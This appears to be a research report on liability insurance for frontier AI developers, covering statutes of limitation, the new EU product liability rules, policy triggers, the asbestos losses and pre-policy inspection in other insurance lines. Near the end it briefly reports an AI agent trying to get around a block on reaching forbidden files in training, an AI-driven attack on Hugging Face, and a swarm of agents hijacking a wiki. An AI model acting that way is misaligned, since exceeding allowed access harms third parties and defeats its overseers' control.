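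A liability insurer might owe nothing on a claim like Oregon's. In 2022, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's general liability policy with the insurer ACE didn't cover opioid lawsuits by two Ohio counties, because the counties were seeking to recover their own economic losses rather than damages for particular people's injuries. Other American courts have read similar policies more generously.

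### How long can an injured person wait?

A statute of limitations gives an injured person a fixed time to sue. California allows two years for most personal injuries and wrongful deaths. If that time always ran from the injury, many people with slow diseases would lose their claims before they knew they were ill. American courts therefore often apply a discovery rule, which starts the period when the person knows, or should know, enough to sue. The Supreme Court took this view in *Urie v. Thompson* (1949), which concerned a railway worker who had breathed silica dust for about 30 years before learning that he had a lung disease.

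States differ on what an injured person must know before the time limit for suing starts. A patient whose kidneys failed in 2030 might not learn until 2033 that a model had chosen the dose. With a two-year limit, the patient could still sue in 2034 if the state counts from when the patient learned the cause, but the deadline would have passed in 2032 if it counts from when the patient learned of the injury. Children can have several more years. California generally pauses the clock until an injured child turns 18, so a 12-year-old harmed by a chatbot in 2027 could sue until 2035.

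Some states also have a statute of repose, which ends liability a fixed time after the sale, even if nobody could have discovered the injury. For products, Tennessee generally allows ten years and Texas fifteen, with exceptions for some diseases that develop slowly. California has no general limit of this kind. A statute of repose helps an insurer by setting a date after which no more claims can come, but a developer that sells in every state can't count on the shortest limit.

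### The new European rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law for products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 law, so a developer could face different rules for a model launched in November 2026 and a successor launched after the change.

Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and that a provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. As under American products liability, an injured person must prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Only people, not companies, can claim. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity. Eversheds Sutherland's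 *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the rules expressly include medically recognised psychological harm, which makes them relevant to cases like Raine's.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale. The Directive removes this defence if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. A model that runs on the developer's own servers probably stays within the developer's control for its whole working life.

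The Directive still lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product, although member states may narrow this defence. The developer in the dosing case would struggle to use it, because a test with the right drug and the right patients would have exposed the error.

Claimants have three years to sue. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* says that this period starts when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product's release. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says that this limit rises to 25 years where medical evidence shows that an injury's symptoms are slow to emerge. The kidney patients' 2034 claim would fall within the ten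 years, which end in January 2037. The cancer patients would need the longer period, which would end in 2052.

Retraining an AI model could extend those limits, because a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. A developer may retrain a model many times, and courts will have to decide how much retraining counts as substantial.

Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. Germany's national version goes further, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If a defendant refuses to disclose, German courts will presume that its product was defective. They can also order disclosure from companies outside the lawsuit, such as software suppliers, but those companies may withhold trade secrets, and their refusal creates no presumption of a defect. A patient who sued only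 the hospital-software firm could therefore ask for the frontier developer's documents. An insurer that kept a copy of an audit report could presumably face the same request.

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany published its Act on 27 October. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson found no draft law on 4 December. If a country is late, its older law generally continues to govern disputes between private parties. Italy has also adopted a separate decree on AI harm, which Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* dates to September. The decree creates a rebuttable presumption that the AI system caused the harm and lets victims sue the liability insurer directly.

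### Which year's policy pays?

An occurrence policy pays for harm that happened during its term, whenever the claim arrives. A claims-made policy pays for claims first made during its term, usually only if the policyholder's mistake came after a stated retroactive date. The buyer can pay extra for an extended reporting period, which covers later claims over mistakes made before the policy ended. In the standard American claims-made form for general liability, the automatic extension for harm that nobody has yet reported is only 60 days. The buyer can add an unlimited extension for up to twice the annual premium, but must ask for it within 60 days of the policy's end. With other policies, insurers sell extensions of a few years.

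The table shows how these terms apply to the kidney claim, assuming the policies cover this kind of harm and have large enough limits.

| What the developer bought | Who pays the 2034 claim? |
|---|---|
| Occurrence policies for every year from 2027 to 2030, and none later | Insurers from those years |
| Occurrence policies for 2027 and 2028 only | Those insurers, unless the court counts only the year when the damage emerged |
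| Claims-made policies renewed through 2034, with a retroactive date before the mistake | The 2034 insurer |
| Claims-made policies, with a new insurer and a retroactive date of January 2031 | The developer |
| Claims-made cover that ended in December 2029, with no extension | The developer |
| The same, with a five-year extension | The 2029 insurer |

The retroactive date is easy to set too late. If the date is 1 January 2027 and the model is released that month, the insurer could argue that the mistake was training the model on bad data in 2026, before that date. The developer's training records might prove that the insurer is right.

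Continuous renewal is also less dependable than the table suggests. When reports of kidney damage arrive in 2030, the developer will have to disclose them on its next application, and the insurer can then exclude the model or decline to renew. Many claims-made policies let the buyer report such circumstances before the term ends, and then treat any later lawsuit as a claim made in that year. A developer that reported the injuries in 2030 could therefore still use its 2030 policy for a lawsuit filed in 2034. Bloomberg Law also warns about policies limited to a "declared and scheduled" model. If the developer drops the retired model from the list in 2029, later policies may not cover it.

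The first audit matters more to an insurer under an occurrence policy than under a claims-made policy. An insurer that signs an occurrence policy in 2027 remains responsible for that year's injuries, however badly it judged the model. A claims-made insurer can read new deployment records before each renewal and change its price or withdraw. Withdrawing protects the insurer but leaves the developer without cover just as the danger becomes visible.

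### When many lawsuits count as one

Many claims-made policies treat lawsuits arising from the same mistake as a single claim, made when the first lawsuit arrived. Suppose that each year's policy has a $5 million deductible per claim and pays at most $50 million above it. Ten patients are owed $20 million each, and five sue in 2034 and five in 2035. If the claims are combined, the 2034 policy pays $50 million and the 2035 policy pays nothing. If they are separate, each year's claims exceed their deductibles by a total of $75 million, so each policy pays its $50 million limit, for a total of $100 million.

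Joining claims can instead help the developer. Suppose a hundred patients are owed $2 million each. Each separate claim falls below the deductible, so the insurers pay nothing, but they would pay $50 million if the claims were treated as one.

The ChatGPT cases could support arguments for and against joining claims. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the coordinated suits arise from one model, GPT-4o, and that the court found they share questions of law and fact. An insurer could cite that to join them. The other side could cite a ruling covered in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and the two estates sued OpenAI in different courts. A federal judge let both cases continue because the chatbot's role in the killing might differ from its role in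 the suicide. Neither court was interpreting an insurance policy, though, and these clauses are often worded broadly enough to join claims that share only some facts.

### Reserving for claims that nobody has made

An insurer has to hold reserves for injuries that have happened but haven't yet led to a claim. Actuaries usually estimate these reserves from how quickly claims arrived in the past. Suppose patients have claimed $10 million by the end of 2030, and in similar business a quarter of the final cost has usually been claimed by that point. The insurer expects $40 million in total and reserves $30 million for later claims. If the $10 million is only a tenth of the final cost, the total is $100 million and the reserve is $60 million too small. Nobody has a past pattern of frontier AI claims from which to estimate that share.

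Claims-made insurers have less of this problem because by the end of a policy year they know about nearly every claim that falls under it. They still have to estimate what those claims will cost, and a long extended reporting period brings back much of the original uncertainty.

New law can also make old reserves too small. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* warns that changes in privacy or copyright law can apply to earlier policy years, when insurers hadn't priced for them. It also cites DES, a drug doctors gave to pregnant women, which caused cancer in some of their daughters decades later. Many daughters couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so in 1980 California's Supreme Court let them recover from the manufacturers according to market share. If courts did the same for AI, an insurer could have to pay for harm from a model made by its client's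 competitor, which it never had a chance to inspect.

### What asbestos did to insurers

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that manufacturers put into insulation, brake linings and building materials. Breathing the dust can scar the lungs or cause cancer. One of these cancers, mesothelioma, affects the lining of the lungs or abdomen and commonly appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. About 27 million Americans worked with or near asbestos between 1940 and 1979.

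Insurers sold the manufacturers ordinary occurrence policies, which had no deadline for claims, and priced them mostly on recent losses. Those losses were low, partly because the diseases developed slowly and partly because sick workers usually went to their employers' workers' compensation schemes instead of suing the manufacturers. In 1973, in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the companies that made the insulation Clarence Borel had installed for 33 years, because they hadn't warned him of the danger. Thousands of other workers could then bring similar claims, exposing insurers to losses on policies whose premiums they had spent long before.

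The policies covered injury during their term, but nobody could say in which year a worker's lungs were injured. Courts gave three main answers. In *Forty-Eight Insulations* (1980), a federal court divided the cost among the insurers for the years when the worker breathed the dust, and made the manufacturer pay for any years without insurance. In *Keene* (1981), another court held that every policy from the first exposure until the disease appeared could apply, and let the manufacturer choose one to pay the whole claim, up to that policy's limit. *Eagle-Picher* (1982) put the injury in the year when the disease became apparent. For a $1 million claim spread evenly over 20 years of exposure, five of them uninsured, the manufacturer would pay $250,000 under *Forty-Eight Insulations* but might pay nothing under *Keene*.

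The same dispute could arise over a model that harms people gradually. The kidney patients would want to claim on policies from as many years as possible, and an insurer that sold cover only in 2027 would argue that the damage happened after that year.

In *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), Stephen Carroll and colleagues at RAND counted about 730,000 people who had filed asbestos claims against more than 8,000 companies by the end of 2002. The claims had cost $70 billion by then, of which claimants received about 42% after legal costs and other expenses. In the early 2000s, the rating agency AM Best expected American insurers to lose $65 billion to asbestos claims. By the late 2010s, it had raised that estimate to $100 billion.

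Lloyd's of London was especially exposed because its members had insured and reinsured American companies for decades. Groups of investors called Names backed the policies with everything they owned. Each group normally closed its accounts after three years by paying a later group to take over the remaining claims. A Name who joined in 1980 could therefore inherit policies from the 1940s, and if the payment was too small, the newcomers covered the difference. Lloyd's lost about £8 billion for the years 1988 to 1992. Asbestos was a major cause, along with pollution claims and disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion. Many Names were ruined. In 1996, Lloyd's moved its liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a separate company, Equitas. Ten years later, Berkshire Hathaway agreed to provide it with up to $7 billion of additional reinsurance.

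### Could anyone have warned them?

Some of the warnings about asbestos were public, and one came from inside the insurance industry. In 1918, Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, wrote that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the work was unhealthy. In 1930, a British government study of 363 asbestos workers found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them, and in about four-fifths of those with 20 or more years in the trade. The link with cancer became hard to dismiss in 1964, when Irving Selikoff and colleagues reported 45 deaths from cancer of the lung or its lining among 632 American insulation workers, compared with the between six and seven they had expected.

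The manufacturers' files contained more, including a 1935 letter in which Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, told a lawyer at Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Lawyers for sick workers obtained his correspondence only in 1977. An insurer that had read it 30 years earlier would have learned that executives knew of a danger and preferred not to publicise it.

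An underwriter in 1950 could not have predicted the size of the bill from these records, because it depended on *Borel*, on later rulings about policy years, and on how much asbestos builders and shipyards would go on to use. But the records were good enough for deciding whether to add an exclusion, ask for warning labels, or set a deadline for claims after the policy ended, since none of those decisions requires a forecast of the final bill.

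In February 1982, Neville Russell, an accounting firm that checked accounts at Lloyd's, warned Lloyd's that nobody could reliably calculate the asbestos liabilities. Lloyd's went on recruiting Names, some of whom later sued for fraud and lost, although in 2002 the Court of Appeal found that Lloyd's had wrongly described its auditing as a rigorous system for estimating outstanding liabilities.

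## Where has a search before the policy worked, and where has it failed?

The companies that insured asbestos manufacturers mostly didn't look for the danger before issuing policies. Five other lines where insurers do look first give some evidence on whether it helps: title, boiler, warranty, pollution and cyber insurance. Pollution insurance is the closest precedent for frontier AI, because its insurers faced slow harm to strangers and had almost no past claims to learn from. They searched before issuing policies, and their market still collapsed within about five years.

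### Title insurance

A person buying a house needs to know that the seller owns it and that nobody else has a claim on it. Before issuing a title policy, the insurer or its agent searches the public records for old deeds, mortgages, unpaid taxes, court judgments and rights of way. MBA NewsLink's *Title Insurance Premium Volume Grows 14%* cites a survey of title professionals, who said more than 80% of property purchases require reviewing at least 11 documents.

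Suppose the search turns up a $30,000 tax debt attached to a $400,000 house. The seller usually pays it out of the sale money, so the defect is gone before the policy starts. If nobody clears the debt, the insurer lists it as an exception and won't pay for it. The policy still covers what the search missed, such as a deed forged in 1998. When a claim is valid, the insurer either compensates the owner or pays lawyers to clear the title, according to the actuarial firm Milliman (2024).

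Title insurers pay out little of their premium income in claims. American title insurers collected $18.5 billion in premiums in 2025 and paid just over $667 million in claims, or 3.6 cents per dollar of premium, according to their trade association (ALTA, 2026). *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), a report from the association of state insurance regulators (NAIC), gives 57 cents for property and casualty insurance as a whole. The title figure counts only claims paid during the year, while the other includes changes in reserves, but that difference can't explain a sixteenfold gap.

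Title insurance is largely a search service sold with a policy, and most of the premium goes on expenses. CEIC's *United States Title Insurance*, which republishes the regulators' data, gives a median expense ratio of 96.65% between 2012 and mid-2024, compared with 25.8% for property and casualty insurers in 2025.

High prices may also make the payout look small. PropertyCasualty360's *What's the Problem With Title Insurance* (2006) summarises a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, which criticised weak competition among title insurers and said that title insurance was the only kind whose regulators didn't require insurers to justify premiums by their costs. But even if competition halved premiums and claims stayed the same, insurers would pay out only about 7 cents per dollar of premiums. More importantly, most houses would probably have a sound title without any search, so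 we can't tell from these ratios how many claims the search prevents.

A title search can also miss a forged deed, because it looks genuine in the public record. Milliman's *2025 Analysis of Claims and Claims-Related Losses* (2025), written for ALTA, attributes about 40% of the cost of claims on refinanced homes to fraud and forgery that no records search could find. For all transactions, the share was 29%. These claims averaged about $207,000 on refinanced homes, while other claims averaged about $30,000. An auditor reading a developer's test logs would have the same trouble if somebody had altered them first.

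Title insurance claims can arrive more than 20 years after the sale, so a long tail doesn't by itself make a search useless. The insurer doesn't have to predict what people will do after the sale, because the policy mainly covers defects that already exist when the buyer takes ownership.

### Boiler insurance

HSB, the Munich Re subsidiary that now sells AI cover to small firms, began in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. A year earlier, a boiler explosion had destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* and killed more than 1,100 people. The company's inspectors examined a boiler before accepting it and regularly afterwards. They tapped the plates with hammers, looked for corrosion, tested the safety valves, and sometimes tested the boiler by filling it with water under pressure. The policy paid for damage if the boiler exploded, but an owner who refused to repair a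 dangerous fault could lose the cover.

By the late 1880s insurers' inspectors were recording tens of thousands of boiler defects a year and condemning several hundred boilers. That is good evidence that they found real faults in time to fix them. It is harder to say how many explosions they prevented. The national count of explosions kept rising into the twentieth century as factories installed more boilers, and it fell after states began to regulate boiler construction, starting with Massachusetts in 1907. Insured boilers probably exploded less often than uninsured ones, but owners who neglected their boilers were also less likely to invite an inspector, which could explain some of the difference.

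A boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. Investigators blamed a crack hidden under an overlapping seam, where an inspector couldn't see it. More inspections of the same kind probably wouldn't have found this latent defect. Construction rules later restricted such seams, which removed the fault from new boilers without relying on inspectors to find it.

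### Warranty insurance for company sales

When one company buys another, the seller makes promises about the business in the contract, such as that its accounts are accurate and it has paid its taxes. Warranty insurance (called representations and warranties insurance in the US) pays the buyer if one of those promises is false. The insurer does little searching of its own. It reads reports by the buyer's lawyers and accountants, questions these advisers on a call, and often decides in a week or two.

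A buyer paying $200 million for a software company might typically have a policy that covers losses of up to $20 million, with the buyer bearing the first $1 million or so. If the buyer's accountants find $3 million in unpaid sales tax, the insurer excludes it, and the buyer asks for a lower price or makes the seller promise to pay. Before the policy starts, the buyer's deal team also has to declare that it knows of no promise the seller has broken. If the buyer discovers two years later that the company had overstated its revenue, the policy pays. The insurer usually excludes any subject the buyer didn't investigate.

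AIG, one of the larger sellers of these policies, has reported that about one in five leads to a claim, usually within 18 months, so the review clearly misses a lot. The business survives because the cover is limited to a small part of the purchase price, the buyer bears the first losses, and most false promises come to light quickly. A frontier developer would want a much higher limit, and its claims would take much longer to emerge.

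An insurer can rely on the buyer's search here because the buyer will own whatever problems the search misses, and so has good reason to look hard. Nobody has quite that role when a frontier developer applies for liability insurance. The developer's internal test reports are more like the seller's account of the business. A large investor or a hospital group deciding whether to use the model might come closer to the buyer's position, although neither would bear most of the harm to patients.

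### Pollution liability

American insurers stopped covering slow pollution, such as a leaking waste dump, under general liability policies in the early 1970s. Anderson Kill's *Site Pollution Liability Insurance* (2012) dates the first separate policies to the middle of that decade. However, the Minnesota Department of Commerce's *Environmental Impairment Liability Insurance and the Insurability of Minnesota Risks* (1984) found that cover was largely unavailable until 1980. The 11 insurers that gave the department national figures issued or renewed 197 policies in 1981 and 1,547 in 1983.

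These insurers rarely agreed to cover a site without a risk assessment. The buyer hired an independent firm, typically for $5,000 or more, to visit the site and report on the chemicals there, how they might escape, who lived nearby, and how seriously managers took environmental rules. The report belonged to the buyer, who could read it before deciding whether to send it to the insurer.

Each policy named the sites it covered, so the insurer could leave out a site that looked bad and still cover the company's others. The insurer paid for injuries to outsiders and damage to their property, but usually not for cleaning up the buyer's own land. All the policies were claims-made, with limits of $5 million to $20 million per claim. This was a careful way to sell liability insurance by the standards of the time.

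The early claims were low and didn't show an obvious failure. From 1981 to 1983, the 11 insurers earned about $49 million in premiums and expected to lose about $9 million on the claims reported to them, or 19 cents per dollar of premium. The true figure was probably higher, because they hadn't finished estimating the claims from 1983 and claims were becoming more frequent.

Then the market shrank abruptly. For *Hazardous Waste* (1988), GAO surveyed facilities that had disposed of hazardous waste on land about the insurance they had carried. The table shows their cover for gradual pollution.

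| | 1982 | 1984 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 7 | 19 | 12 |
| Policies | 14 | 76 | 17 |
| Total cover | $232 million | $1,394 million | $212 million |
| Median price per $1,000 of cover | $1.20 | $2.70 | $13.17 |

Federal rules required these facilities to show that they could pay up to $6 million a year for gradual pollution. At the median price, that much insurance would have cost about $7,200 in 1982 and $79,000 in 1986. GAO's figures include 12 insurers in 1986, eight of which had written only one policy each. This suggests that slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society exaggerate only slightly when they describe AIG as the only pollution insurer left. Some facilities also satisfied the regulator with policies that gave them no protection, because the deductible equalled the entire cover.

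### Why the site surveys didn't save the market

Incomplete records were part of the problem. In an industry survey cited by GAO, underwriters and risk assessors described their experience in 1983. They reported that applications were most often incomplete about how the company had disposed of waste in the past and what was in the groundwater. Insurers needed this information to assess leaks that had already begun. An assessor could inspect the drums in the yard but often couldn't tell what an earlier owner had buried there.

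But the insurers left before surveyed sites had produced heavy losses, so bad surveys don't seem to have been the main reason they left. GAO and the Minnesota department put more weight on changes in the law and on reinsurers.

Superfund, a federal law passed in 1980, made companies pay to clean up pollution that had been legal when they caused it. Liability was strict and also "joint and several", meaning one company could owe the whole bill if the others had disappeared. To price that risk, an underwriter had to know about every company that had ever used the same dump. Courts also held general liability insurers responsible for slow leaks the insurers thought they had excluded. In *Jackson Township* (1982), a New Jersey court ruled that an insurer had to defend a town whose landfill had contaminated 97 wells.

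Minnesota passed its own strict liability law in 1983. Four of the eight active insurance programmes then refused to cover any site in the state, and the other four became more selective. Yet the 12 insurers surveyed had received only eight claims from Minnesota, all made to the same insurer, which expected a loss on only one of them, estimated at $111,000. The insurers objected that they didn't know how the courts would interpret the new law, and a clean report on a particular factory couldn't resolve that uncertainty.

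Reinsurers mattered even more, because an insurer might pass on 75% or more of its pollution premiums to them, sometimes to 50 or more companies. By the first half of 1984, American reinsurers were spending $126 on claims and expenses for every $100 of premium across all their business. A leading London pool stopped accepting pollution risks that January, and others followed over the next year. Without reinsurance, an insurer that had read the site report could no longer sell the policy, however good the site was. ERAS, a pollution programme, had left the whole American market by December 1984, although its members included Hartford Steam Boiler, which had more than a century of experience in inspecting things before insuring them.

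The surveys helped some insurers stay in the market. GAO found that the companies thought to be having some success relied heavily on risk assessment and rejected a relatively high share of applicants. They could do this because they had thousands of factories and dumps to choose from. There are few frontier AI developers, so an insurer that rejected most of them would have hardly any customers.

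The market later recovered, and by 2000 it was a billion-dollar business. Insurance Journal (2001) reported that a normal site policy cost $3,500 to $7,500 a year, while premiums for a site with a known problem could start at around $50,000. Insurers were still nervous, and two of the four that one broker approached declined to cover a clean, six-month-old warehouse in Arizona within a mile of a Superfund site. By the time EPA (2006), the federal environmental agency, surveyed nine insurers, site policies also covered the cost of cleaning up other people's land.

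By then, courts had spent 20 years deciding what Superfund meant, and assessors had been working from a common standard for investigating a site's history since 1993. It's hard to separate the effects of these two changes, but the recovery suggests that site surveys were sensible but couldn't make up for unsettled law and a lack of reinsurance. Frontier developers now face unsettled law and scarce capital too.

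### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers face attackers who try to get around whatever the insurer checked. Insurers traditionally began with a security questionnaire. Many now also scan the applicant's network from outside, looking for old software or a login page that anyone on the internet can reach. If they find a weakness, they may require a repair before signing, charge more, or refuse coverage. The policy covers future attacks as well as weaknesses that neither side has found.

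In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out that the questionnaires often fail to capture how a company has configured its protections, so insurers have set most premiums by revenue or industry. The economist Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion from the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with state regulators, many of which started from the applicant's revenue or assets and made only modest adjustments for security.

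Insurers didn't expect the wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, in which criminals locked companies' files and demanded payment. In response, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Claims on stand-alone American cyber policies reached roughly 70% of premiums in 2020 and fell below 50% by 2022. Insurers had begun to demand stronger security controls in the meantime, but the higher premiums would have lowered the ratio even if no customer had become safer.

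Studies that compare controls with later claims are more informative. In 2023, Marsh McLennan matched customers' questionnaires with their claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off services they didn't need, were more than five times less likely to have had an incident. Companies that used multi-factor authentication, the control insurers had pushed for hardest, were only about 1.4 times less likely, even when they used it everywhere it mattered. These are correlations from self-reported answers, and careful companies tend to do many things well at once.

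External scans don't rely on self-reporting. The cyber insurer Coalition reported that customers whose remote-desktop service was visible from the internet in 2023 were about two and a half times as likely to make a claim. Coalition uses its scanning to market its policies, so an independent study would be more convincing. But the finding is useful because the insurer can see the weakness without asking and the customer can fix it in an afternoon, which is often not true of audit findings.

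### Will insurers price AI risk well or make it safer?

Schwarcz, a law professor, and Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar, think insurers will do neither for most generative AI, and their main evidence is cyber insurance. An insurer learns to price a risk from past incidents, but companies don't have to report most AI incidents, and victims may never learn that an attacker used AI. Old incidents also become a poor guide when the technology changes. Without good data, the insurer has to examine each customer, which requires technical experts it probably doesn't employ. Brokers and customers will press it to keep the examination short, and a competitor may offer a policy with fewer questions.

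If the insurer can't tell careful customers from careless ones, it charges them similar premiums, and spending on safety earns no discount. It also doesn't know which safeguards to demand. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on what makes AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and red-teaming. They expect insurers to concentrate on reducing their customers' legal liability, for instance by having lawyers run the investigation after an incident, which can leave the underlying danger unchanged. They make an exception for risks such as accidents with self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough to produce good data. For other risks, they would start with laws requiring companies to report incidents and safeguards.

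In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replied to an earlier version of this argument. He works for the insurance start-up AIUC, but finished the underlying research before he joined. He accepts that insurers may price individual AI systems badly, but says they can still do some good if their prices are about right across the market. He takes cyber insurance's profits as evidence that coarse measures such as company size and industry are good enough for pricing at that level. And if premiums rise with the scale of deployment, a developer pays more as it exposes more people to its model.

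This part of the reply seems weak for frontier developers. If an insurer charges $1 for every $1,000 of AI revenue, a developer whose AI revenue grows from $2 billion to $4 billion pays an extra $2 million. That is 0.1% of the added revenue, which is unlikely to slow the developer down. A rival of the same size that spends millions on more testing gets no discount.

Trout's better argument is that insurers can make safety controls a condition of cover. Cyber insurers eventually agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' unease with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. This approach works even when insurers can't price the risk accurately, because they can require a control without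 knowing exactly how much it reduces expected claims. Trout also says that insurers have begun to replace annual questionnaires with continuous scans, and that AI has an advantage over early nuclear power because red-teaming a live model is fairly cheap.

The insurer still has to choose the right controls. Marsh McLennan's figures suggest that even after roughly two decades of selling policies, cyber insurers' favourite requirement was one of the less effective ones. Schwarcz and Wolff's point about customers demanding a short examination may apply less to frontier developers at the moment, because they want far more cover than anybody will sell them and so can't easily threaten to go elsewhere. They can go without insurance, though, and the richest probably would if the examination became too intrusive.

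Trout (2025) argues more cautiously, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. He sees the most potential for this in catastrophes that injure outsiders, because companies tend to neglect rare disasters and may not have the money to pay for them. He sees much less in product accidents, because customers can already punish a dangerous product by leaving. The dosing case is closer to a product accident, since the hospitals could stop buying the software. So even on Trout's theory, insurance may add little safety in the kind of case an insurer could most easily afford to cover.

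### What separates success from failure

Four conditions seem to explain most of the difference between these lines. The record must be complete, the defect must exist before the policy starts, the risk must stay roughly the same afterwards, and someone must be able to repair what the search finds or exclude it from coverage. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Line | Complete record? | Defect in the past? | Stable risk? | What happens to a finding? |
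|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Nearly, apart from forgery | Yes | Yes | Repair or exclusion |
| Boiler | Mostly, by examining the boiler itself | Partly, since wear continues | Yes, between visits | Repair |
| Warranty | Only where the buyer looked | Yes | Yes | Exclusion or a lower price |
| Pollution, early 1980s | No | Often | No | Exclusion of the site |
| Cyber | No | Partly | No | Usually repair |

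Only title insurance comes close to meeting all four, and the others have had to make up for what they lack. Boiler inspectors return because metal corrodes. Warranty insurers accept an incomplete record but cover only a fraction of the purchase price. Cyber insurers face the least stable risk and rely on short policies, low limits and repeated scans. Early pollution insurers also had short policies and modest limits, but these didn't protect them when a change in the law affected every site at once.

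How well a search would work for a frontier developer depends on what the policy covers. The wrong dosing rule is in the model on the day of release, much as a forged deed is in the land records on the day of a sale. An insurer could therefore copy the title policy and cover only faults already present in one named version. It would still have to guess how many hospitals will use that version and which liability rule the courts will apply. If the policy instead covered everything the developer released during the year, a search in January could reveal little about a model finished in September. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the newest model at the end of a one-year policy could handle tasks eight times as long as the newest one at the start.

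The choice between repair and exclusion matters most to the people who might be injured. If an audit finds the dosing error before release, the developer can correct it or stop the model from answering such questions, and no patient is harmed. But the insurer can protect itself just as well by excluding kidney injuries and selling the rest of the policy. If the developer then releases the model unchanged, patients are still hurt, and the developer has no insurance for their claims.

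## What records of training and deployment could an insurer inspect?

A frontier developer's records are private, most are only a few years old, and the developer largely decides which ones to keep. A title searcher, by contrast, works from public deeds that a county may have kept for a century. The developer's records are still detailed, because engineers need them to repeat a training run or work out why one failed. An insurer could learn a lot from them about how the company made a model, but much less about what the model told a particular doctor five years ago.

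### The records a model leaves

A developer first gathers data, mostly text, and may note where each batch came from and under what licence. It then trains the model for weeks or months. Software logs the settings and progress of each run and regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that moment. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the better attempts. Engineers call a set of tasks and its scoring rules an environment. The developer tests the result, and managers decide whether to release it. If they do, customers start producing records of their own.

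| Stage | Record | What an underwriter could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sources, licences, filtering rules | Whether the developer had a right to the data |
| Training | Run logs and checkpoints | Which versions exist, and when a fault first appeared |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, scoring rules, sample attempts | What behaviour the developer rewarded |
| Testing | Every result, including repeated tests | Whether the developer published only the good ones |
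| Release | Minutes, sign-offs, staff objections | What managers knew at the time |
| Use | Usage logs and customer numbers | How many people rely on the model, and for what |
| Incidents | Complaints, alerts, investigations | How often things go wrong and how fast staff react |
| Safeguard changes | Dated settings for filters and monitoring | Whether the model still has the protections it had when tested |
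| Retirement | Shutdown date and final version | When new exposure stops |

Checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, could settle a dispute over when a mistake arose. If the kidney patients sue in 2034 and the insurer says the mistake came before its retroactive date, an expert could test each checkpoint with the same dosing question to see when the wrong answer first appeared. But a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and several times that with the data needed to resume training, so developers have a reason to delete most of the intermediate versions.

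Reinforcement-learning environments can be revealing, though an underwriter might not think to ask for them. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes a May 2026 training task that required online files the agent had no permitted way to reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept trying, including by looking for a way around the block. OpenAI had also trained the research model behind most of the July attack to be highly persistent. An underwriter who knew both facts would have had reason to ask questions well before anyone outside the company was affected.

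Records of release decisions matter mostly in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good safety documentation helps a developer show it took due care. It also cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. A court could likewise find against a developer that skipped a cheap test, even if all its competitors skipped it too.

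Usage logs could help insurers price cover for AI agents. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) based prices on each agent's trace, the record of the actions it took, and on the value of what the customer had exposed to it. On a simulated portfolio, the average pricing error was $17,700 when price depended only on the product and $569 when it depended on the trace. This comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers had also used their own rules to calculate losses from the traces. On 5,000 real coding runs, their danger score identified the more dangerous of two runs only about 64% of the time. They also conclude that this kind of pricing requires an agent with a fixed role and limited permissions. A frontier developer's insurer would therefore want logs sorted by use, with hospitals' use recorded separately from programmers'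 use.

### How much can the auditor see?

An insurer can read a developer's public documents, but the developer chooses what goes into them. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. An insurer that relied on OpenAI's publications would have missed it.

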